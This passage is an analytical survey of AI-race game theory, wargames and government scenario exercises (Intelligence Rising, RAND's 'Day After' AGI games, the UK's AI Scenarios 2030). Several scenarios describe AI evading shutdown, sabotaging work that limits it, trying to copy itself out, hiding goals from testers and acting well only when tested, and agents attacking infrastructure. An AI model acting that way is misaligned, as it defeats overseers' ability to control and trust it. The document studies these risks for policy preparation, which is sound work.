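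Conitzer's own example is two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles and the house is flammable, everything burns, so the other may as well enjoy some too. He thinks people could end up in this position out of habit. The neighbours have always used tiny candles, and one day the shops sell only huge ones. AI companies have similarly become used to everyone pressing ahead with each new method.

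### What follows for an agreement

These two versions of the race call for different agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back is unreliable because each party gains by breaking it. When *r* is 0.75, the gain from cheating is 0.25, so a treaty would need a penalty larger than that. In the Stag Hunt, nobody wants to cheat on a partner who is keeping the agreement, so the parties need assurance that the others will keep it.

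In the shared-risk case with *r* at 1.5, a party that starts loses 0.5 whatever the other does, while a party that holds back loses 1.5 if the other starts and nothing otherwise. Holding back is therefore the better choice as long as the chance that the other will start is below one in three (0.5 ÷ 1.5). If *r* were 10, that threshold would rise to nine in ten. Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, but only if both sides recognise it, because a party that thinks *r* is 0.25 will start anyway.

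Anthropic's position that it expects to pause if other leading developers verifiably do so makes sense in a Stag Hunt, as does Kaplan's argument against stopping alone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a purely self-interested company would continue after its rivals had stopped. Conitzer suspects that the risks are somewhere between fully separate and fully shared. With *r* at 1.5, the parties can still get stuck in a race as long as the second project adds less than two-thirds of the danger of the first.

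In Intelligence Rising, when two teams deploy transformative AI in the last turn, each rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance of a bad ending is 30 per cent with one system and 51 per cent with two, so the risks largely add up. If the facilitator rolled once for both teams, both systems would be safe or unsafe together, and the chance would stay at 30 per cent. Running some sessions each way would show whether players notice the difference.

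The model leaves out much of what led to bad outcomes in the games. Its parties can't steal each other's work, bomb a data centre, change government or negotiate, and they agree on the size of the danger. Conitzer acknowledges that a real developer may never face a single button, although an agreed red line could create one. He also stresses that nobody knows the value of *r*.

Conitzer saw the extent of that disagreement at a meeting of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, where his working group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One person refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with suggestions, from fixing software vulnerabilities to preventing the AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concludes that they had different futures in mind. Some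 pictured a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots, or AI whose thinking people could no longer follow. Better computer security would help a great deal in the digital case, but perhaps very little if people could not understand what the AI was doing.

### Openness, independence and access

Anyone can check Conitzer's model by hand. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the date, facilitator and type of client for every game they studied and describe how they arrived at their findings, which is far more than OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed about its exercises. Readers still cannot tally the evidence themselves, because the study does not reproduce the forms or record each game's outcome.

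Neither the game nor the model comes from an AI developer, but the game's creators are not neutral about its subject. One of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. A fund linked to the effective altruism movement, in which concern about those risks is common, paid for the early research, and all five conference sessions took place at the movement's events. Clients paid for about half the games. None of this makes the findings wrong, but sceptics might build a different technology tree and see the races unfold differently.

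Both also depend on what outsiders can see. Conitzer gave an ordinary AI model a single instruction to train the largest language model it could. It trained one and then found ways to improve it, though the result was still poor. He could only guess what companies manage with better models and far more computing power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that people who rely on public information may have a flawed picture of AI research. They want governments to require more disclosure, even if only to officials.

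Officials with that information would also need four to five hours to play a full session. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), Gruetzemacher said he wanted to run the game for members of the Trump administration, but that attempts at a much shorter version had failed. AI companies have played the game at least four times, though the study does not report their games separately.

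## RAND's exercises for a simulated US National Security Council

RAND, an American nonprofit that has done research for the US government since the 1940s, runs two-hour AI exercises that need no preparation. They take about half as long as a full game of Intelligence Rising. Players act as the president's most senior security advisers rather than racing to develop anything. They meet after something has already gone wrong and have to agree on what to recommend.

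### How a Day After game works

The National Security Council coordinates American foreign and defence policy, and its Principals Committee brings together the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in an emergency. In a RAND game, 10 to 16 people play these officials, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser, who runs the meeting. Players speak for their departments but need not imitate their real leaders.

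An expert opens the first turn by briefing the players on the crisis and answering their questions. The players then discuss what the United States should try to achieve and consider several courses of action proposed by their fictional staffs. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks how their first decisions look in hindsight. Some groups also "backcast", working back from the crisis to identify what people could have done earlier to prevent it or limit the damage.

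The method predates the current interest in AI by many years. RAND used its "Day After" format to study the spread of nuclear weapons, and then for the exercise described in *Strategic Information Warfare*, a crisis involving attacks on information systems. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that the method might suit AGI because they think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. They think policy will more probably grow out of particular crises, which officials can at least prepare for. RAND therefore uses the games to find out which questions officials would need to answer, which capabilities they would wish they had, and which playbooks should be written beforehand.

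The AI executives who are planning for a public revolt also expect the laws to come after a disaster. A government that learns from disasters has to survive the first one, and an intelligence explosion might not leave it time to apply what it learned.

RAND calls the platform for these games Infinite Potential. According to RAND's Rich Girven, by October 2025 its researchers had played nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, for more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games, played between October 2025 and February 2026, that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate RAND game about how countries develop and deploy AGI.

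### An attack without a culprit

Four groups played the Robot Insurgency scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. The scenario begins after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attackers targeted driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible.

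All four groups discussed that question first, because each answer called for a different response.

| If the attacker is | Players favoured | China would be |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and pre-empting further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | The enemy |
| Terrorists | Building a broad international coalition | A desirable member |
| AI agents outside anyone's control | Locking down networks before the agents could spread | An essential partner |

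The United States could hardly ask China to help secure the world's networks while mobilising against it around Taiwan. Waiting for better evidence was also unattractive because players feared a second attack, and they said that not knowing whether one was coming would push them towards more aggressive measures.

The participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

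Players in every group also wanted to switch off the machines at risk, but they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or how a shutdown would affect the people who relied on them. With nothing better available, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure, which names whole sectors of the economy rather than particular systems.

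In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. This seemed more far-fetched in spring 2025 than it did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Any group that had spent the first turn preparing to confront China now needed China's help, and players in all four groups said they would want a back channel to Beijing already in place.

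All the groups wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area, presumably including much of what the players were trying to save. One group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that any joint response would depend on. In two groups, some players thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

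Smith and colleagues turned these discussions into a list of seven capabilities and five playbooks. The capabilities include targeted shutdowns, rapid analysis of unfamiliar AI models, communications that a hostile AI could not compromise, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. The playbooks would cover public messages, diplomacy, shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, continuing to develop AI for cyberdefence during an attack, and rules of engagement for a kind of enemy no military has fought.

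The playbooks are still topics rather than plans. For example, an official who wanted to stop every driverless taxi in one city would need a law that allows it, a contact at each company who can act at any hour, a stop command that works even if the attacker controls the network, and a way to get the passengers home. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into such machines, but in two groups others raised concerns about security and civil rights. Many of the machines might also come from foreign manufacturers, who would have to cooperate.

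RAND plans to show future players draft playbooks and ask them to find the faults. It may also rerun the scenario with players who can identify the attacker quickly. If those players still couldn't agree on a response, better attribution should be a lower priority.

One assumption in RAND's games makes the government's position look worse than it might be. RAND sets the games 12 to 18 months ahead but tells players to assume that technology and world politics have hardly changed and that today's vulnerabilities remain. This gives the attacker a year or more of AI progress that the defenders don't get. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that defenders would have new tools too.

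### A company that says it has AGI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which players respond to an apparent breakthrough rather than an attack. American intelligence first learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company crosses a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

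Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They also discussed what was holding American companies back, and often proposed more investment and looser energy regulation. They also suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players disagreed most sharply over how dangerous the technology itself was. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American research or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about threats to humanity would accept a smaller lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

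How urgently players wanted to act depended on how they defined AGI, as Sarma and colleagues had found in exercises from 2024. It also depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Players who thought so favoured more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

A simple calculation illustrates these players' disagreement. Suppose the American company is three months ahead of its Chinese rival when its new AI triples the speed of its research. Three months later, the rival reaches the same point and its research also triples in speed. By then the American company has done nine months' worth of ordinary research, so the gap in capability has grown from three months' worth to nine, but the rival still reaches every milestone three months after the leader. Whether AGI gives a lasting advantage therefore depends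 on what the leader can do with the larger gap while it lasts. It might build defences, or it might stop the rival altogether, as in the endgame that Altman called terrible.

In *AGI Rideout* (2026), two other RAND researchers, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, warn against expecting one state to dominate the world after an intelligence explosion, because countries that expect this may behave unpredictably and misread one another. In the exercises, players who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China, the kind of behaviour that worries Frelinger and Mueller.

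### Losing access to Chinese networks

Players were even more willing to escalate in Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the plot. China has built LING MAO, an AI system that analyses, writes and repairs software. American spies start to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks as vulnerabilities are fixed faster than ever before. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications, and Taiwan's systems fail just before a typhoon. The evidence points towards Beijing but doesn't prove that the Chinese government ordered the attacks. LING MAO might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might be taking advantage of the confusion.

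Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished. Some considered stealing the model. They worried that the balance of power might shift for good, and several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They were alarmed partly because China was repairing its own computers, which a country would also do if it wanted only to defend itself. The runner-up likewise attacked the leader in quite a few games of Intelligence Rising. Because the two games have different rules, their similar results are better evidence than either would be alone, though many players in both come from the same policy research community.

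### A virus and a propaganda campaign

In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND has run this scenario more often than the other main ones. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

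Players disagreed about how much AI changed the problem. If AI only helps people who could already make biological weapons, the government can concentrate on those people. If it lets many others make them, restricting the AI models becomes more attractive, but this could delay medical research and commercial development. Players also debated what level of threat would justify retaliation.

Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also be useful against a natural virus. That makes it a relatively safe investment for a government that is unsure about AI. The exercise provided clearer evidence for this old public health need than for what to do about AI models. The British pandemic exercises had revealed such needs long before, but getting governments to meet them was harder.

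RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026 by former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, a Chinese influence campaign exploits Americans' anger about AI and their fears about jobs and safety, and then attackers physically target AI infrastructure.

The players had trouble telling protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage apart in time to respond. They considered conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber measures too slow. State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND also reports that players concluded hostile messages worked because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This last finding needs more caution because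 RAND's scenario determined how the public responded, so the game is evidence only of what players believed.

### Loss of control in 26 games

The reports on single scenarios can't show which preparations would help in several crises. RAND's synthesis on loss of control combines 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. They used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, European Energy, Business and Civil Society, and one about the geopolitics of energy on the Korean Peninsula. The aim was to find out what governments and other institutions should prepare before a crisis, which decisions would matter most during one, and which playbooks they would need.

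The synthesis treats loss of control as broader than AI agents escaping human direction, and considers a period in which public trust in institutions and economic stability might collapse along with technical control. Robot Insurgency, in which the agents clearly have escaped, is not among the five scenarios. In Cyber Surprise, escape is one of three possible explanations, and two of the other scenarios are about energy. A government could learn from the synthesis how to keep its institutions functioning through an AI crisis, but the 26 games did not all test how to contain a runaway system.

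Combining scenarios helps anyone with a limited budget decide what to buy. A secure way to contact AI companies is a better purchase if players in both an energy crisis game and a cyberattack game ask for it. But every game uses the same two-hour format, and notetakers look for the same categories of need, so some of the agreement between games may come from the method.

The number of games also overstates the evidence. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) draws on 26 games held from April 2025 to May 2026. These include Business and Civil Society games too, so some sessions probably count towards both totals. Players feared that a few companies with transformative AI could resist oversight and influence politics in their favour. They also expected job losses to overwhelm retraining schemes and unemployment systems while falling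 income-tax revenue left the government with less to spend.

### What players could see of the developer

As RAND describes them, none of the five main scenarios depicts automated AI research inside a company, let alone an intelligence explosion.

| Scenario | What the AI does | What players know about its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Crosses a performance threshold | An American company says this is AGI and wants help |
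| Robot Insurgency | Spreads through networks and takes over factories | They need to find out who made or owned the agents |
| Cyber Surprise | Analyses, writes and repairs code | It is Chinese, but they have no reliable intelligence on how capable it is |
| Viral Uplift | Generates a dangerous virus | They debate whether to restrict AI models |
| Societal Warfare | Provokes fears about jobs and safety | Many members of the public distrust AI companies |

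Two Moonshots comes closest to depicting recursive self-improvement. A company that had just automated its own research might well tell the government that it had reached AGI, and might need more electricity or protection from spies. But the players respond to the company's announcement rather than to what its AI does next. LING MAO writes software, so it can do some of the work of AI research, but in the plot it is used as a cyber weapon, not to design a better version of itself. The idea of self-improving AI is familiar at RAND. Mueller, who co-wrote the Societal Warfare report, expects AGI to be capable of a lot of self-improvement with minimal human involvement.

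Players in the Principals Committee games couldn't inspect a developer or question its leaders. Everyone at the table represented the government, and players got their information from intelligence reports, public news and the expert who briefed them. In Two Moonshots, they wanted a way to check the company's technical claims. In Cyber Surprise, they didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed. Players of Robot Insurgency pointed out that most AI expertise is in private companies, and that the government would have to rely on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing.

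RAND therefore recommends that the government learn to evaluate frontier AI systems without relying on what developers report about themselves. It also recommends playbooks for dealing with the dominant companies, covering everything from ordinary information-sharing to emergency intervention. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that independent evaluation would be hard without legal powers.

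RAND could test the problem directly by adding a chief executive to Two Moonshots. An earlier RAND exercise, on information warfare, included people from the telecommunications and information industries. A player might ask the chief executive how much of last month's research the AI had done and whether anyone had checked it. The executive could refuse to answer, or offer the full records on condition that no other agency saw them. The officials would then have to decide what they could make the executive disclose, and whether they had anyone who could understand it.

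### Who the players were

Smith and colleagues break down the players in each run of Robot Insurgency.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Of the 50 players, 17 had worked in government as principals or staff. Everyone in the last group had done so, while nine of the 12 players in the third group were junior analysts. Because the groups differed in this way, a concern that all four raised does not depend on a single kind of player. But four runs are too few to tell whether officials behave differently from analysts, and RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

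The discussions were probably better informed about AI than a real meeting would be, because RAND sought officials whose agencies dealt with AI or might be affected by it, then added people recommended by its invitees and its own AI experts. In a real crisis, the secretary of the Treasury might be thinking about rogue AI for the first time. But real principals would know things the players did not, such as what the president had privately promised China.

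*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three exercises that used the same method with people closer to power, senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet facing large-scale cyberattacks by criminals who had exploited FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing. Officials at this level, though not ministers themselves, can say which powers their ministries have and may be able to fill a gap in those powers afterwards.

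### From the players' wishes to RAND's advice

RAND's researchers influence the discussion before it starts by writing the crisis and the courses of action. The facilitator then decides which questions to pursue. This isn't unrealistic, since a real national security adviser also controls the agenda, but another facilitator might have drawn out different concerns.

The notetakers also interpret the discussion, recording both the capabilities and playbooks that players ask for and those that the conversation seems to imply. In Robot Insurgency, for instance, players said they needed to understand the AI, and the researchers inferred that the government should be able to assess and study AI models rapidly. This inference is reasonable, but it falls somewhere between a player's request and an analyst's recommendation. Smith and colleagues state whether one, two or all four groups raised a point,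 which is more precise than the "often" used in the Intelligence Rising study. They do not report what each group finally advised the president.

Players also don't have to pay for the new capabilities they request. They can ask for both backup power systems and a team of AI analysts, so their requests don't show which should come first. RAND could give each group enough money for two of the seven capabilities and start the second turn with only those two in place.

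The recommendations in Societal Warfare are less closely tied to what happened in the exercise. The players struggled to attribute the campaign and respond in time, which supports RAND's recommendations for faster attribution and clearer coordination with the states. Societal Warfare also recommends retraining workers, teaching the public about AI, and getting AI companies to make credible safety commitments. These may be good ideas, but a two-hour simulation of a security council cannot show whether retraining would make a population less receptive to Chinese propaganda.

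For the report on economic and social disruption, RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes, then reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness. Using the tool makes hundreds of games easier to compare, but it could also leave out an objection that only one player raised, and outsiders can't check for such omissions without the notes.

Philanthropists helped pay for much of the programme. Donors to the Robot Insurgency report include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND paid for the Societal Warfare and economic reports from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts and its investment fund. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. They could still affect which subjects are studied, and RAND's researchers say they deliberately emphasised loss of control in the Robot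 Insurgency scenario. However, China, a traditional concern of American defence planners, is the rival or suspected attacker in most of the main scenarios.

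## The UK government's five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* on 15 June 2026. It describes five futures in which British civil servants can test any policy that AI might affect. The office worked on it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, hopes that departments will use the scenarios as a shared baseline, but every page carries the line "This is not a statement of government policy".

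### How 32 combinations became five

The method comes from an earlier set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the office drew up in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. They grouped 27 uncertain factors into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and interesting, regardless of how likely they were.

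For the 2026 version, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six, and scored each one from 1 to 5. It rewrote four of the old scenarios and replaced the fifth, rather than starting again from the 15,625 possible combinations of scores. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in workshops, and 16 outside experts reviewed drafts or gave advice. The experts included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

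| | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 or 5 marks the edge of what GO-Science considers plausible in 2030, so even a 1 for capability means much better AI than today's. In the table, the fastest progress occurs only with the worst security and the least cooperation, so officials can't use these scenarios to test whether an agreement with China could survive an intelligence explosion.

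### Four futures without an explosion

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because chips and specialised data run short and current methods reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. AI spreads about as slowly as electricity did in the early twentieth century. Job losses mostly affect junior staff. Cyberdefences keep pace with attacks. The United States keeps a narrow lead, although China is better placed to use AI in factories.

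In Open Frontier, AI has the same capabilities but different owners. Open-weight models nearly match the best private ones, and Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe. Companies in the most exposed industries lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Criminals and hostile states use AI to run cyberattacks that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of their systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. This scenario is especially relevant to governments that expect loss of control only with superintelligence, because here it happens even though progress has slowed.

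In Augmented Growth, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or more. Several American companies lead the field. People stay involved in most decisions, partly because there aren't enough chips to replace them. Unemployment remains stable and wages rise. Earlier accidents have led Britain's allies to adopt shared safety standards, though they can't confirm that every country complies.

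In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is equally capable, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market. From 2029 most firms automate work that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. The systems generally do what their operators want, but criminals can still misuse them. Britain imports its AI, so much of the profit goes abroad, and the country has little bargaining power.

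Automated AI research appears in all four scenarios. In the first two, AI speeds up the research without taking it over. In the other two, it does a large share of the work, but computing power and good data are scarce, so returns diminish and the feedback loop fades.

### Take-Off

In Take-Off the loop does not fade, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task. GO-Science explains this in a single sentence, attributing it to automated research "triggering rapid recursive improvements", helped by larger training runs, better algorithms and better software around the models. According to the more cautious evidence annex, full automation would probably require AI that has original ideas and masters tasks whose results are hard to check. Without that, human decisions could set the pace even in a highly automated laboratory.

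The scenario doesn't explain how AI overcame these obstacles, which company's AI did so first, or whether anybody decided to let the AI train its own successor. A department can therefore use the scenario to rehearse responding to the result, but not to rehearse deciding whether to prevent it. *AI 2027* includes such a decision, when the committee votes on Agent-4.

There is no timetable for the acceleration either, except that decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs happen in years. The most specific delays are in access to new systems. The leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership, and the US government gets each new system first. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. Publicly available systems are about six months behind the best ones. If research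 were moving at ten times its normal pace, that gap would equal five years of ordinary progress.

The leading AI system has acquired a hidden, unintended goal of resisting human control. It already runs critical systems and quietly sabotages work that might limit its freedom. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work. Officials are focused on winning an arms race and dismiss the warnings. People still approve important decisions, but they mostly rubber-stamp advice they can't understand. Unemployment is above recession levels while the economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind. Each side fears that even a small lead could let the other disable its defences.

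GO-Science deliberately left new British policy out of all five narratives so that departments can add their own and see what changes. In Take-Off, the government has few options left by 2030, because Britain has lost much of its influence, gets new models late and would be testing a system that is good at deceiving its testers. The useful decisions come earlier, such as which hospitals, power stations and payment systems to hand over to AI, and whether to keep their staff able to run them without it.

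GO-Science declines to estimate how likely each scenario is. This stops departments from preparing only for the one judged most likely, but it also means that an official who can take only one precaution can't tell from the scenarios whether Take-Off is a remote danger or the most probable of the five.

### One policy in five worlds

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they test a policy against all five scenarios and look for the conditions that help it or make it fail. In the third, they add a shock, such as the failure of a policy everyone expected to work. The guidance also lists questions for readers, which Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) presents as six recommended actions. One is what a department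 would need to measure to know which future it was heading towards. Each department has to work out its own answer, which would be a set of triggers.

A stress test might examine a hypothetical British rule requiring developers to give the AI Security Institute 30 days with every new frontier model before releasing it in the country.

| Scenario | What happens to the rule | What officials might change |
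|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It works, and slow progress makes a month's delay cheap | Cover misuse of older models too, such as faked election videos |
| Open Frontier | It fails, because anyone can download a model published abroad and strip out its safeguards | Test models after publication and spend more on cyberdefence |
| Augmented Growth | It works best, since allies with common standards could share the testing | Develop ways to check on countries that may be cheating |
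| Transformation Economy | It holds only if two American companies think Britain is worth the wait | Negotiate access together with other countries |
| Take-Off | It fails, because the system is in use in America months before Britain sees it and hides its goals from testers | Seek access before the developer uses the model internally |

The rule fails in both Open Frontier and Take-Off because it depends on a release in Britain, and by then the danger already exists elsewhere. Skilled testers would be useful in all five scenarios, so the government could sensibly hire them before drafting the law.

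It could then add a shock. In one of GO-Science's examples, agreed safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across everything it might do. If that happened in Augmented Growth, the rule would give false reassurance in the scenario where it had seemed to work best.

### The health department's version

McLean writes that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies. GO-Science describes the work of only one of them, the Department of Health and Social Care.

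The department treated highly capable AI as a certainty and asked how the health and care system would use it. It therefore kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It examined how each would affect patients, staff, fairness, and the health and care systems. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, sorted their anonymised answers by theme and used them to refine the scenarios.

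The case study doesn't name any policy that the department tested or changed as a result. It is good evidence that a department can adapt the scenarios to its own field, but it doesn't yet show that the scenarios have altered a decision.

Dropping the two slow futures was also risky. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some organisations from using AI in health care. If the health service had trained fewer doctors because it expected AI to do more of their work, Slow Burn would have exposed the mistake.

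### A think tank's 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its own scenarios of advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 factors and kept nine that could change major decisions and did not simply follow from one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions give 512 possible combinations of answers.

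The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, usually by looking at two or three answers at a time. This is efficient because ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, but it also makes each judgement matter a lot. For instance, the team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because it thought AI would not otherwise become urgent enough for national security. But RAND's Two Moonshots begins with something close to such a race, when China commits $200 billion to AGI before anyone has it.

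The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, which 20 experts then helped revise. The team excluded people with direct ties to industry, whereas GO-Science consulted staff from Google DeepMind and IBM. Neither organisation assigns likelihoods to its scenarios. The two sets are not fully independent, because two experts advised both projects and the think tank was encouraged by the British government's use of the same method.

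The biggest difference is that the Centre for Future Generations made automated research one of its nine questions, while GO-Science treats it as one part of capability. The think tank can therefore combine automated research with different kinds of politics. In Licensed Utopia, one of its endings, automated research advances almost to the limit of the benchmark the team uses to track it, but steadily and under control. An official could use that scenario to fill the gap in the British set.

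### What changed after 2023

The British government needed its first scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They are dated January 2024 but did not appear until April 2025. Each narrative lists turning points imagined for 2025, a year that had already begun when the scenarios were published.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
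| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Capability falls from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | None | A more hopeful future replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Security falls from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 |

GO-Science expects more from AI than it did in 2023, even though Open Frontier has a lower capability score. In the 2023 "Wild West" scenario, the main advances by 2030 were long, convincing videos and text that nobody could identify as AI-generated. In Open Frontier, the new version of that scenario, AI writes nearly all the code, yet this counts as a slowdown. Expectations for the top systems have also risen. The most advanced system in the first set could work on one task for days or weeks, while AI in the middle of the new range handles projects that would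 take a person a month or more.

The new fast scenario, Take-Off, also goes further than the old one, Advanced AI on a Knife Edge. In the old scenario, a company announces something it calls AGI shortly before 2030. The system may be able to improve itself rapidly, but existing safeguards have held so far. Its evaluators can't be sure whether it really behaves well or only does so because it recognises a test. In Take-Off, AI has already improved itself rapidly and has succeeded in deceiving people about its behaviour.

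The newer set leaves out the useful advice for policymakers that GO-Science gave after each story in 2023. For the Knife Edge world, GO-Science said policymakers should make sure that developers had designed ways to recall and contain a dangerous model well before they needed them. Take-Off comes with no such advice, although its readers need it more.

The earlier project also held workshops with members of the public, who ranked safety above capability. They liked the AI Disappoints scenario best. One participant found the other scenarios gloomier and said that in this one "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

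### A fixed date in a fast year

GO-Science chose to describe the state of the world in 2030 because it feared that details about particular models would soon be out of date. But by June 2026, some of its predictions for 2030 already seemed to describe the present. In Slow Burn, the slowest future it considers plausible, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Anthropic, an unusually enthusiastic user of AI, had reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May.

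The length of tasks AI can complete provides a rougher check. GO-Science cites METR's estimate that in February 2026 the best models completed about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours. Its evidence annex says this length doubles roughly every seven months, while Kokotajlo now thinks it doubles every four. A 160-hour working month is 3.7 doublings from 12 hours.

| If the length doubles every | Three working days (24 hours) | One working month (160 hours) |
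|---|---|---|
| 7 months | September 2026 | April 2028 |
| 4 months | June 2026 | May 2027 |

On the slowest of the report's three paths, AI handles software tasks that take people days, and on the middle path, tasks that take them a month or longer. If either trend held, AI would reach the slowest path's level in the year of publication and the middle path's level two or three years before 2030.

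This doesn't prove the scenarios wrong. GO-Science warns that these tests cover well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that they don't measure messier work or how quickly organisations adopt AI. A model that succeeds half the time is far less dependable than the AI described in Augmented Growth. In 2030, hospitals and courts may well look much as the slower scenarios describe, even if AI companies reach the middle path long before then.

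Fixing the date is a bigger problem for Take-Off, which begins in 2029, than for the other scenarios, because a year's difference matters most there. Clark thinks it more likely than not that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, and Pachocki thinks AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. If they are right, a department that schedules its preparations for 2029 will finish them too late. If the acceleration instead comes in 2033, officials may have already put Take-Off aside as a failed prediction.

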